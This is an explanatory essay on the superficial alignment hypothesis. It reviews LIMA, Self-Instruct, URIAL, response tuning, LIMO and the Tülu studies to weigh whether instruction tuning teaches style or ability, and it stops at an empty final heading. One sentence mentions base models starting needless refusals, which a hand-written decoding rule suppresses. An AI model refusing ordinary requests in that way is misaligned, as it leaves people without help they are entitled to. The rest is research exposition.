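# What instruction tuning teaches: Yizhong Wang's results and the superficial alignment hypothesis

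## The superficial alignment hypothesis and the sources for Wang's position

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and skill from the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text, and that the later stages, which turn it into an assistant, mostly teach it a style of answering. Researchers at Meta and three universities named the hypothesis in 2023. Yizhong Wang, a computer scientist who led some of the early work on the later stages, has published evidence both for and against it.

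### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions like it, since lists of questions are common on the web.

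Instruction tuning is further training on examples that pair a request with a desired response. Post-training is all training after pretraining. It covers instruction tuning, training on people's preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to produce responses that earn higher rewards. In this literature, "alignment" means roughly the same as post-training and does not refer specifically to safety.

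Training works by pushing down a number, the loss. For one example with request *x* and a response made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the usual instruction-tuning loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. In words: take the probability that the model gives to each token of the desired response, given the request and the response so far, take the negative logarithm, and add up. If a three-token response gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their product is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.30. The tokens of the request serve as context and add nothing to the sum. In pretraining the same sum runs over all of the text. There are variants: *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* counts the request's tokens too, and reports that this helps most when requests are long and responses short, or when there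 are few examples.

The loss formula does not distinguish style from content. Training on a response that opens with "Great question" and then gives the year of a treaty raises the probability of both the phrase and the year. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what tuning teaches. They use the term elicitation when a prompt or training brings out an ability the base model already had, rather than teaching it a new one. The superficial alignment hypothesis is in effect the claim that post-training is nearly all elicitation.

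### The LIMA experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, a base model has already learned the many styles of writing found on the web, and alignment selects the one that suits a helpful assistant. Zhou and colleagues drew the testable corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough if tuning mainly teaches style.

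They started from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, and tuned it on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. Four hundred examples came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team wrote another 200 and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks that Wang had led. They wanted the requests to be varied and the responses to sound alike. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they dropped answers that were too short, too long or written in the first person.

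Crowd workers then compared pairs of responses to 300 test prompts and marked which was better, or that neither was. They rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. Alpaca 65B is a more informative comparison because it has the same base model as LIMA. Zhou and colleagues tuned it on 52,000 machine-written examples, a dataset based on Wang's Self-Instruct method, and the crowd workers still tended to prefer LIMA.

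Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. With a 7-billion-weight model and ChatGPT as the grader, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the score, while filtering the answers for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when the team tried to converse with it. After they added 30 sample dialogues and tuned again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. The 30 dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model to converse from nothing.

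The headline figures are weaker than they look, though. LIMA's responses were judged as good or better in 43% of cases, so people preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. Zhou and colleagues call LIMA less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often produces a weak response. The main measures also all rely on people or another model judging how good a response seemed. A forum critique, *MetaAI less is less for alignment*, lists the human evaluators as the first problem with the experiment. LIMA is good evidence that a thousand carefully prepared examples can make a strong base model useful to talk to, but the experiment hardly tested whether more examples would have made it better at algebra.

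### Three claims in one

A commenter on another forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, found the phrasing of the hypothesis "a bit vague". It runs together at least three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others:

- A few examples suffice. This is about quantity.
- Tuning adds no new knowledge or ability. This is about what the model can do afterwards that it could not do before.
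- What changes is style and format. This is about which features of the responses differ.

Suppose a library has an unpublished scheme of shelf marks whose rules would fit on a page. The staff tune a base model on 200 pairs of book descriptions and marks, and it then assigns the correct marks to new books. A few examples were enough, but the model learned a rule that no pretraining text contained, and its answers became correct while their tone stayed much the same. Now suppose instead that the scheme was all over the web, that the base model could already apply it one time in five, and that the staff needed 50,000 examples to make it reliable. In this case tuning arguably added no new ability, but the claim that a few examples are enough is false.

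Format can be hard to separate from the content of an answer. Zhou and colleagues noticed that performance generally improved when responses consistently acknowledged the question before answering it. They guessed that this format helped the model form a chain of thought, meaning written intermediate steps before the final answer. If so, changing the format improved the answers themselves.

Critics of the hypothesis have therefore challenged different claims. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that scores on skills such as math and coding keep rising with the number of tuning examples, following a power law, which is evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, challenged the claim about style. They defined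 superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining its output layer alone, and found that reasoning tasks need more than that.

### Superficiality in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, set out to replace the vague terms with a measurable one. They borrowed from algorithmic information theory, which gauges the information in a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A task *T*, for them, is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance δ is the length of the shortest program *P* whose expected score reaches δ:

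$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The conditional complexity *C*(*T*_δ | θ) is the same minimum for programs that can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count toward the program's length. For school math at 90% accuracy, a program that starts from nothing would have to parse English, plan the steps and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long, while a program that can use a pretrained model might need only a few lines. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks of practical interest are complex by themselves but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The definition doesn't specify how short the program must be or how well it must perform. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw no principled cutoff, so they mapped the whole trade-off between length and performance.

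No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general. What one can do is write a program that works and measure it, which gives an upper bound. Each program here was a Python script plus the data that it loads, with standard software libraries not counted. Some programs carried a prompt, others a set of training examples, and others a small block of extra weights to attach to the model. The model itself compressed the prompts and examples, so that predictable text cost few bits. (The size of a compressed text is the same kind of sum of negative log-probabilities as the tuning loss.)

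The team measured three tasks: school math problems from the GSM8K test, translation from English to French, and IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, all with public training data. On the math problems, the pretrained models alone scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. The scripts for the prompting methods take up 3,704 bits without a prompt, so if this program was one of those, the prompt took up less than a hundred bytes. That is far too little to teach arithmetic, so the gain looks like nearly pure elicitation. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The best instruction-following scores required a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which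 is still far less than the terabytes used in pretraining.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. In their results, pretraining made good scores reachable, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach them. The best math score they could get from Olmo3 7B was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Reaching the best scores after pretraining could still take a long program, about 5 million bits for Olmo3 7B and 50 billion for SmolLM3. After post-training, going beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference.

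That supports the hypothesis, with some large qualifications. Storing every weight of SmolLM3 takes about 50 billion bits, so that figure may reflect an inefficient program more than the difficulty of the task. Post-training had also exposed both models to training material for the math and instruction tests, which could explain part of the drop in program length; the team ran translation and a further task to check for this. SmolLM3's post-training was also extensive. It used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, about 150 gigabytes, and raised the best math score from 58.4% to 82.8%, a level that none of the programs built on the pretrained checkpoint had reached. A better program might have reached it, since the method yields only upper bounds on program length, but the gain does not look like a mere change of style.

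The definition also settles less than its precision suggests, because it measures only the amount of information, not its content. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reasonably answer Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition, since a short program may reach a good score even where the best score needs much more information. But in the library example, the page of rules would make a short program, and the task would be complex without a language model because a program would have to interpret descriptions of books. The example therefore counts in favor of the hypothesis, even though the model learned a rule it had never seen. Task complexity makes precise the claim that little information suffices, but the other two claims need a different kind of evidence.

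### Where Wang stands

Wang finished his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2025. According to his short biography, he was a student researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, where he co-led the post-training of the open language model OLMo. UT Austin's *Natural Language Processing* page lists him as an assistant professor.

Wang gives his view under his own name in two texts. In the introduction to his dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025), he credits pretraining with "a broad understanding of language, factual knowledge, and rudimentary reasoning skills". He describes the models' abilities as "latent potential" and says his work on post-training data aims to "unlock and refine" them. He makes much the same distinction in an undated research statement, *Building the Data Foundation for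 Open and Sustainable AI Development*, where models pretrain "to grasp knowledge and skills" and post-training serves to align them with what people want and "further improve" them. "Unlock" suggests that post-training elicits abilities the models already have. "Refine" and "further improve" allow for more than elicitation, but he doesn't specify how much more in either text.

Wang's research statement does not mention the superficial alignment hypothesis, and neither do the abstract and introduction of his dissertation. No known paper, talk or interview shows him arguing against it by name. Most of the direct connection comes from Zhou and colleagues, who borrow from Super-NaturalInstructions and list Self-Instruct among the works that put quantity of data before quality. Any position ascribed to Wang is therefore a reconstruction, mostly from joint work. According to his research statement,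 he led the first Tülu study, which compared instruction datasets, co-led the second, and advised a large team on Tülu 3. Self-Instruct and the first Tülu study are thus the best guides to his thinking, though a coauthor may have written any given sentence in them.

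## What a base model already knows about following instructions

Wang came closest to stating the superficial alignment hypothesis in *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022), five months before the hypothesis was named. The paper describes a way for a base model to write its own instruction data. Section 6.1 of the first version sets out two extreme hypotheses about human feedback, which here includes human-written training examples. H1 is that human feedback is indispensable to instruction tuning, and H2 is that it is optional because models have already learned about instructions from pretraining. Wang and colleagues conjectured that the truth is closer to H2.

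H2 is narrower than the claim in LIMA. It concerns what models know about instructions and whether people have to supply the training signal, not whether a thousand examples are enough. Someone who accepts H2 could still think that tuning adds skills, as long as the data for those skills can come from a source other than people.

Neither the main text of the May 2023 revision nor Wang's discussion of the method in his dissertation includes the passage. Authors cut passages for many reasons, including space, so the omission isn't evidence that he changed his mind. Both later texts keep a related point, that it would be unsurprising if most of the gains from Self-Instruct went to tasks that are common in the pretraining text. This is what one would expect if tuning mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

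### How GPT-3 wrote its own training data

The base model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 and which has 175 billion weights. Wang and his labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. From there the procedure ran in a loop:

1. A program put eight instructions into a prompt as a numbered list, six from the human-written tasks and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.
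2. A second prompt asked GPT-3 whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 then wrote examples for the instruction. Normally it wrote an input first and then the output. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to match, because otherwise the inputs leaned toward one answer. Asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote correct ones.
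4. A filter compared each new instruction with all the existing ones and kept it only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every one of them was below 0.7. Other rules removed duplicates and examples that were obviously broken.

ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a story about the sea" share five of their six words, for a score of 0.83, so the filter would reject the second.

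The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, at a cost of about $600. Wang and colleagues then tuned GPT-3 on them.

They tested the result on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions that were absent from the training data, giving the model only a description of each task. The score was again ROUGE-L, this time comparing the model's output with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before tuning and 39.9 after. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 using private user data and human-written labels, scored 40.8. On a second test, of 252 tasks closer to what users ask for (emails, social media posts, small programs), two of the authors graded the responses without knowing which model had produced them. Counting responses with minor flaws as acceptable, GPT-3 tuned on its own generated data had an acceptance rate 5 percentage points below that of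 InstructGPT-001.

The data behind these gains was poor. One author checked 200 random examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. The instruction, input and output were all valid in just 54% of the examples.

That is fairly good evidence for elicitation. GPT-3 both generated the data and was trained on it, so only the 175 seed tasks and the filtering rules came from outside the model. If the tuning had worked by teaching correct answers, the errors in about two in five outputs should have seriously hurt the results. Wang and colleagues observed that most of the faulty examples were still partly correct or in the right format, so they could guide the model.

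The score of 6.8 is also a poor measure of what GPT-3 could do. Copying the input of each task scores 14.2 on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. In *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), the earlier paper that introduced the benchmark, untuned GPT-3 scored 45.0 when the prompt contained two worked examples along with the task description. Some of that score may come from imitating the examples' form, since copying the output of a random example scores 28.5. Still, GPT-3 already had much of the ability that Self-Instruct seemed to create, and a better prompt could bring it out.

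When Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on subsets of the data, performance on the 252 user tasks rose with the number of instructions and almost leveled off after 16,000. They then had a stronger model, InstructGPT-003 (the DaVinci003 of the LIMA comparison), rewrite all the outputs but not the instructions or inputs. GPT-3 tuned on this version did 10 percentage points better, so the plateau was partly a limit of the data. But the new outputs were presumably more accurate and also contained knowledge that GPT-3 lacked, so the gain could have come from better eliciting what GPT-3 already knew or from teaching it something new. Tuning GPT-3 on only its own correct outputs would help to separate the two. Noisy data can also do harm. In Wang's later experiments, tuning LLaMA on the Self-Instruct data made it worse at factual questions and coding.

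### More tasks or more examples

In the Super-NaturalInstructions project, Wang's team had already studied which kind of data helps a model with tasks it has never seen. They tuned T5-3B, a Google model with 3 billion weights, on up to 757 tasks and tested it on others. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by roughly the same amount. The number of examples per task mattered much less, and the score stopped improving beyond 64. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A smaller T5 model tuned on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as T5-3B tuned on 128 tasks (48.4).

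This fits H2 quite well. Extra examples of a task teach the model more about that task but apparently little that carries over to new ones, while extra tasks teach it something about reading instructions in general. The result fits less well with the claim that a few examples are enough, because 64 examples for each of 757 tasks is more than 48,000 examples, and the log-linear trend still held at 757 tasks.

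*Super-NaturalInstructions* also estimates what this kind of tuning leaves undone. The team's largest English model, with 11 billion weights, scored 62.0 ROUGE-L on the unseen tasks. A T5 model of the same size, trained on 1,000 examples of each test task, scored 74.3. Part of that 12-point gap may come from matching the wording of the reference answers more closely, which raises ROUGE-L. The rest would be skill that instructions alone did not bring out.

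### Prompting in place of tuning

If a base model already has the abilities of an assistant, a good prompt should bring them out without any change to the weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), a different team at Ai2 and the University of Washington, tried this a year after Self-Instruct in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had tuned as an assistant, respond to requests, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned Llama-2-7b the same request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token.

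Across 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that ranked lower were often words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry", which set the tone, introduce a caveat or begin a refusal. The two models mostly agreed on the words that carried the facts of an answer. They differed more at the start of a response than later.

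These percentages make the case for the superficial alignment hypothesis look stronger than it is, though Lin and colleagues took them as direct support for it. At every position, the base model was continuing text written by the chat model, so the kind of response was already set. The percentages also weight every token equally, although one wrong sign can ruin a 200-token solution. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

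The second half of the study avoids the first of these problems because the base model had to write whole responses by itself. The team's method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token text before every request. This text contains general directions for an assistant and three sample exchanges. The sample responses follow ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a detailed list where suitable, and a short summary. GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to 200 harmful requests.

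Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with the URIAL prompt, slightly below the tuned chat model's 4.47. Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than the versions their developers had tuned. Mistral-7b scored 4.63 against 4.44 for its tuned version, and Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 against 4.67.

Much of URIAL's effect came from style. With sample responses in a plain style and no general directions, Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.18. Yet its score for factual accuracy also rose, from 3.56 with the plain samples to 4.16 with URIAL. Perhaps the richer format led the model to make more accurate statements, much as Zhou and colleagues guessed that acknowledging the question helps a model to reason. Or perhaps GPT-4 gave credit for accuracy to text that only looked authoritative. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test with known answers rather than a judge's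 impression.

Lin and colleagues thought tuning might still be necessary for coding and math, where they found open models weak with or without it. Their evidence for URIAL is therefore strongest for ordinary requests, where a base model from 2023 needed about a page of text to act like an assistant.

### Learning to follow instructions without seeing any

URIAL still showed the model requests paired with good responses, but Hewitt and colleagues removed the requests. In ordinary instruction tuning, a model learns p(*y* | *x*), the probability of a response *y* given an instruction *x*. In their method, response tuning, it learns only p(*y*). They leave the instructions blank, so the data can't teach the model which response belongs to which instruction. In his blog post on *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls that he expected the model to produce nonsense and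 ran the experiment mainly to make sure that it didn't work.

Response tuning did work. The team used LIMA's data and two base models with about 7 billion weights each, Llama-2-7B from Meta and OLMo-7B from Ai2. They included OLMo because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into pretraining, a practice that was becoming common by 2024. A language model then compared the responses with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on the same data, with a correction for length. The response-tuned models won about 43% of the time and the untuned models less than 5%, where equal quality would give 50%.

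Hewitt and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Slightly under a tenth of LIMA's responses open by restating the question, which reveals the missing instruction, but removing these restatements barely changed OLMo's win rate. Replacing the markers for "user" and "assistant" with meaningless letters also made little difference.

The explanation they favor rests on a property they call response ranking. Take an instruction *x* with its good response *y*, and a second instruction, picked at random, whose good response is *z*. A model has the property for that pair if

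$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

so that it finds the matching response more probable than the stray one. Guessing would succeed half the time. The untuned Llama-2-7B succeeded on 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned version on 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. So the base models could already match instructions with responses about as well as the tuned ones. They didn't act on it because some other continuation, such as another question, was more probable than any good response. Response tuning makes response-like text in general more probable, and the ranking the model already has then picks out a suitable one. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), published a month later, describes the same kind of training and likewise concludes that the ability to process instructions comes from pretraining.

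Perhaps, then, a model only needs to learn what good responses look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning on a single narrow task, whose responses would be wrong for nearly everything else. These are the win rates against ordinary instruction tuning:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
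| 1,000 math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems gave a sensible prose answer to a question about how US states got their names. A model trained on math problems wrote in their style when a request resembled them. On most other requests, the only sign of its training was that it tended to end with four hash marks and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. The model trained on chess was the exception, answering nearly everything with a list of moves.

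The team's last experiment involved no training at all. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token by a factor from a hand-written program, and rescaled the products so that they summed to one:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here *w* is the candidate token, *x* is the text so far and *Z* is the rescaling factor. The program has three rules. The first steadily raises the probability of ending the response as it grows longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens. For example, it makes "I" and "should" less likely, because base models often began needless refusals with them. The third penalizes any token already in the response. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best of its single-task versions. Removing the first rule reduced that to 10.4%, and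 removing either of the others also lowered the win rate by several points.

None of the rules contains any information about what an instruction is. This makes the result an unusually clear case of elicitation, although Hewitt doubts that single-task tuning teaches models these particular rules. The standard of success was modest, however. At a win rate of 24%, the judge preferred the ordinary tuned model about three times in four, and that model was itself small and tuned on a thousand examples. Hewitt and colleagues showed that base models readily produce relevant, coherent responses, but did not test whether the content was as good as more extensive tuning could make it.

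### Competition math from 817 examples

These experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and mostly concern whether a model responds suitably to a request. Math was the obvious place for the argument to fail, since Lin and colleagues had made an exception for it. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that it holds there too. They proposed that a small number of carefully worked solutions can bring out sophisticated reasoning if pretraining has given the model the relevant knowledge.

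The researchers began with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that existing models could solve too easily, and selected 817 from the rest. For each problem, they chose a solution with clearly explained steps and frequent checks of the work. They then tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, on these examples. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, its score rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. Tuning the original model instead on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, an existing dataset, lowered the two scores to 6.5% and 59.2%.

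The model also improved on problems unlike the 817 it was trained on, which were all in math and none in Chinese. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48.0% to 66.7%, and its score on Chinese graduate-school entrance problems rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model that much science. More likely they taught it to work at greater length and to question its own steps. When Ye and colleagues compared training on different solutions to the same 500 problems, the best-written solutions led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst, and better solutions generally led to longer responses. This habit could be called a format, but it affects whether the answer is right.

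LIMO is weaker evidence about pretraining than it may seem, because it started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Some of what the 817 examples brought out may have come from that post-training. Many of the candidate solutions came from stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which makes them partly imitation data. To show that pretraining matters, Ye and colleagues tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME. This is good evidence that the examples alone could not supply the ability. But the two models also went through different post-training, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

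Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2026 by including models straight from pretraining in their measurements. A very short program was enough to greatly raise those models' math scores too. But the math problems they used were far easier than AIME's, so competition-level reasoning may still depend on more than pretraining and a few good examples.

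## How the choice of instruction data changes reasoning, coding and factual answers

If instruction tuning mainly sets a model's style, two models tuned from the same base on different data should sound different but solve about the same number of math problems. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the first Tülu study, using twelve public datasets of 15,000 to 210,000 examples each. They rewrote every dataset as a chat between a user and an assistant and tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights.

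### Twelve datasets on one base model

The team tested the models on benchmarks with known answers, among them:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, as a test of factual knowledge.
- GSM8K, grade-school math problems. The prompt includes eight examples solved with a chain of thought.
- BIG-Bench Hard, 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with three such examples in the prompt.
- TyDiQA, questions in 11 languages, each with a passage that contains the answer.
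- HumanEval, short programming tasks with ten attempts at each.
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite a common misconception. Only answers that are both true and informative count.

These are some of the scores for LLaMA 13B:

| Tuning data | MMLU | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDiQA | HumanEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 23.6 |
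| Chain of thought | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 35.5 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 33.4 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 26.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu mixture (seven datasets) | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 41.6 |

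The chain-of-thought dataset, in which people wrote out the reasoning, nearly tripled the math score and lowered the coding score by five points. Code-Alpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, raised the coding score and slightly lowered the math score, from 14.5 to 13.5. The math scores are all multiples of half a point, so the test probably had 200 problems, which would make that drop two problems. On MMLU, the same base model scored 50.6 after tuning on Flan V2, a large collection of language tasks, and 30.4 after tuning on the Self-Instruct data. Eight of the twelve datasets lowered the multilingual score.

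These results count against the claim that tuning changes only style, unless style includes whether an answer is right. They provide little evidence about how many examples a model needs. The chain-of-thought and Flan V2 samples had 100,000 examples each, so the 20-point gap in math between the models tuned on them came from what the examples contained. It is less clear whether the tuned models learned something new or the data brought out, or suppressed, what LLaMA could already do.

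### Taught or brought out

Wang and colleagues write that datasets can "uncover or enhance" specific skills, which allows for both. Several of their numbers favor "uncover".

Tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions lowered the model's BIG-Bench Hard score from 39.3 to 4.5 but raised its MMLU score by seven points. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks have only a handful of possible answers, so even guessing would score well above 4.5. A loss this large looks much more like a change in how the model answers than like lost knowledge. Most likely the model skipped the reasoning or gave its answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept. The responses in Super-NaturalInstructions are short, on average about a ninth as long as those in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by chatbot users. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Flan V2's responses are shorter still and the model tuned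 on them scored 40.8.

The multilingual losses are similar. Wang and colleagues suspect forgetting, since many of the datasets contain little or no text in other languages. Response format may also play a part. TyDiQA scores the overlap with a short reference answer, so a chatty response loses points even when it is right, and the three datasets with the longest responses all caused large drops. At 65 billion weights, tuning on ShareGPT alone lowered the TyDiQA score from 56.8 to 31.6, while tuning on the Tülu mixture, which includes ShareGPT, lowered it only to 56.6.

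The MMLU gain from tuning also shrank as models grew. The Tülu mixture added 13.3 points at 7B, 7.0 at 13B, 3.1 at 30B and 0.5 at 65B. The largest model still got four questions in ten wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve. If the gains came from new facts in the data, the 65B model should have learned at least as many as the 7B model. A better explanation is that the small models already contained more knowledge than their multiple-choice scores reflected, and tuning closed that gap.

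Math fits this account less well. The gains were 15, 26, 17 and 9 points, so even the largest model improved a good deal. The models can't have improved simply by learning to write out their steps, because the untuned models' prompt already included eight examples of that. Wang and colleagues suggest that math and coding differ so much from the other tasks that a model needs training data that covers them well.

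Pretraining mattered even when the tuning data stayed the same. LLaMA 7B had seen 1 trillion tokens in pretraining and LLaMA-2 7B had seen 2 trillion. Before tuning, when given eight worked examples, they scored 10.0 and 12.0 in math. After tuning on the Tülu mixture, they scored 25.0 and 37.0. Pythia and OPT, two older base models of similar size that had seen far less text, reached only 16.0 and 13.5. The longer pretraining evidently helped LLaMA-2 gain more from tuning. It may have given the model a math ability that tuning brought out, or a greater capacity to learn from the tuning data. The scores don't distinguish between the two.

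### More examples of the same task

Raghavendra and colleagues varied the number of examples instead of the kind. The power law they found has the form

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *P* is accuracy, *D* is the number of tuning examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 4, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.19. Such a curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but in their experiments it held up to several thousand examples.

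They also tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the math version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses using the prompt from the LIMA paper, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the math version 0.24% of the time. Anyone who relied on this kind of comparison would have picked the model that was much worse at math.

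To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. They conclude that tuning improves reasoning itself, or at least the model's use of it. They also report that the total number of mistakes correlates better with reasoning errors (*r*² = 0.98) than with formatting errors (0.93), but the difference means little because both figures come from four versions of one model.

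The rising curves are good evidence that a few examples are not enough, but weaker evidence that the base model lacked the ability, since the extra examples may only have made an existing ability more reliable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach the same strong performance.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen's team tried to measure how much of the gain from alignment is shallow. They took a Llama 2 base model and trained only its output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into token probabilities, to imitate Llama-2-chat. Among the 13-billion-weight models, the base model solved 6.6% of the math problems, the version with the new output layer solved 22.6%, and the chat model solved 32.4%. Averaged over two model sizes, the new output layer recovered 58% of the gain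 in math and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. It recovered all of the gain in safety.

In one example, the models were asked for the total price of some pastries. The version with the new output layer set out the steps properly and got each subtotal right, but added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. So style in this narrow sense accounts for much of the improvement in math but not all of it. The rest isn't necessarily a new ability, since the base model may have been able to add those numbers correctly but needed tuning deeper in the network to do it reliably. Llama-2-chat had also been trained on human preferences, so the percentages don't measure the effect of instruction tuning alone.

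Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that instruction tuning "fails to enhance knowledge or skills". They compared ordinary tuning of all the weights with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. LoRA changed the model's wording mostly at the start of sentences, and increasing the number of training examples from 1,000 to 326,000 didn't noticeably improve the responses. Tuning all the weights changed the wording throughout and made the responses less accurate. Many of the errors were details borrowed from similar examples in the training data.

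The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Most of it comes from GPT-4 and human experts rating responses to open-ended requests, and the team deliberately left out standard skill benchmarks. The LIMA comparison showed that such ratings can miss a threefold difference in math accuracy. The study is better evidence about factual accuracy in conversation, where tuning on open datasets seems to have helped little and sometimes did harm.

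### New facts and their cost

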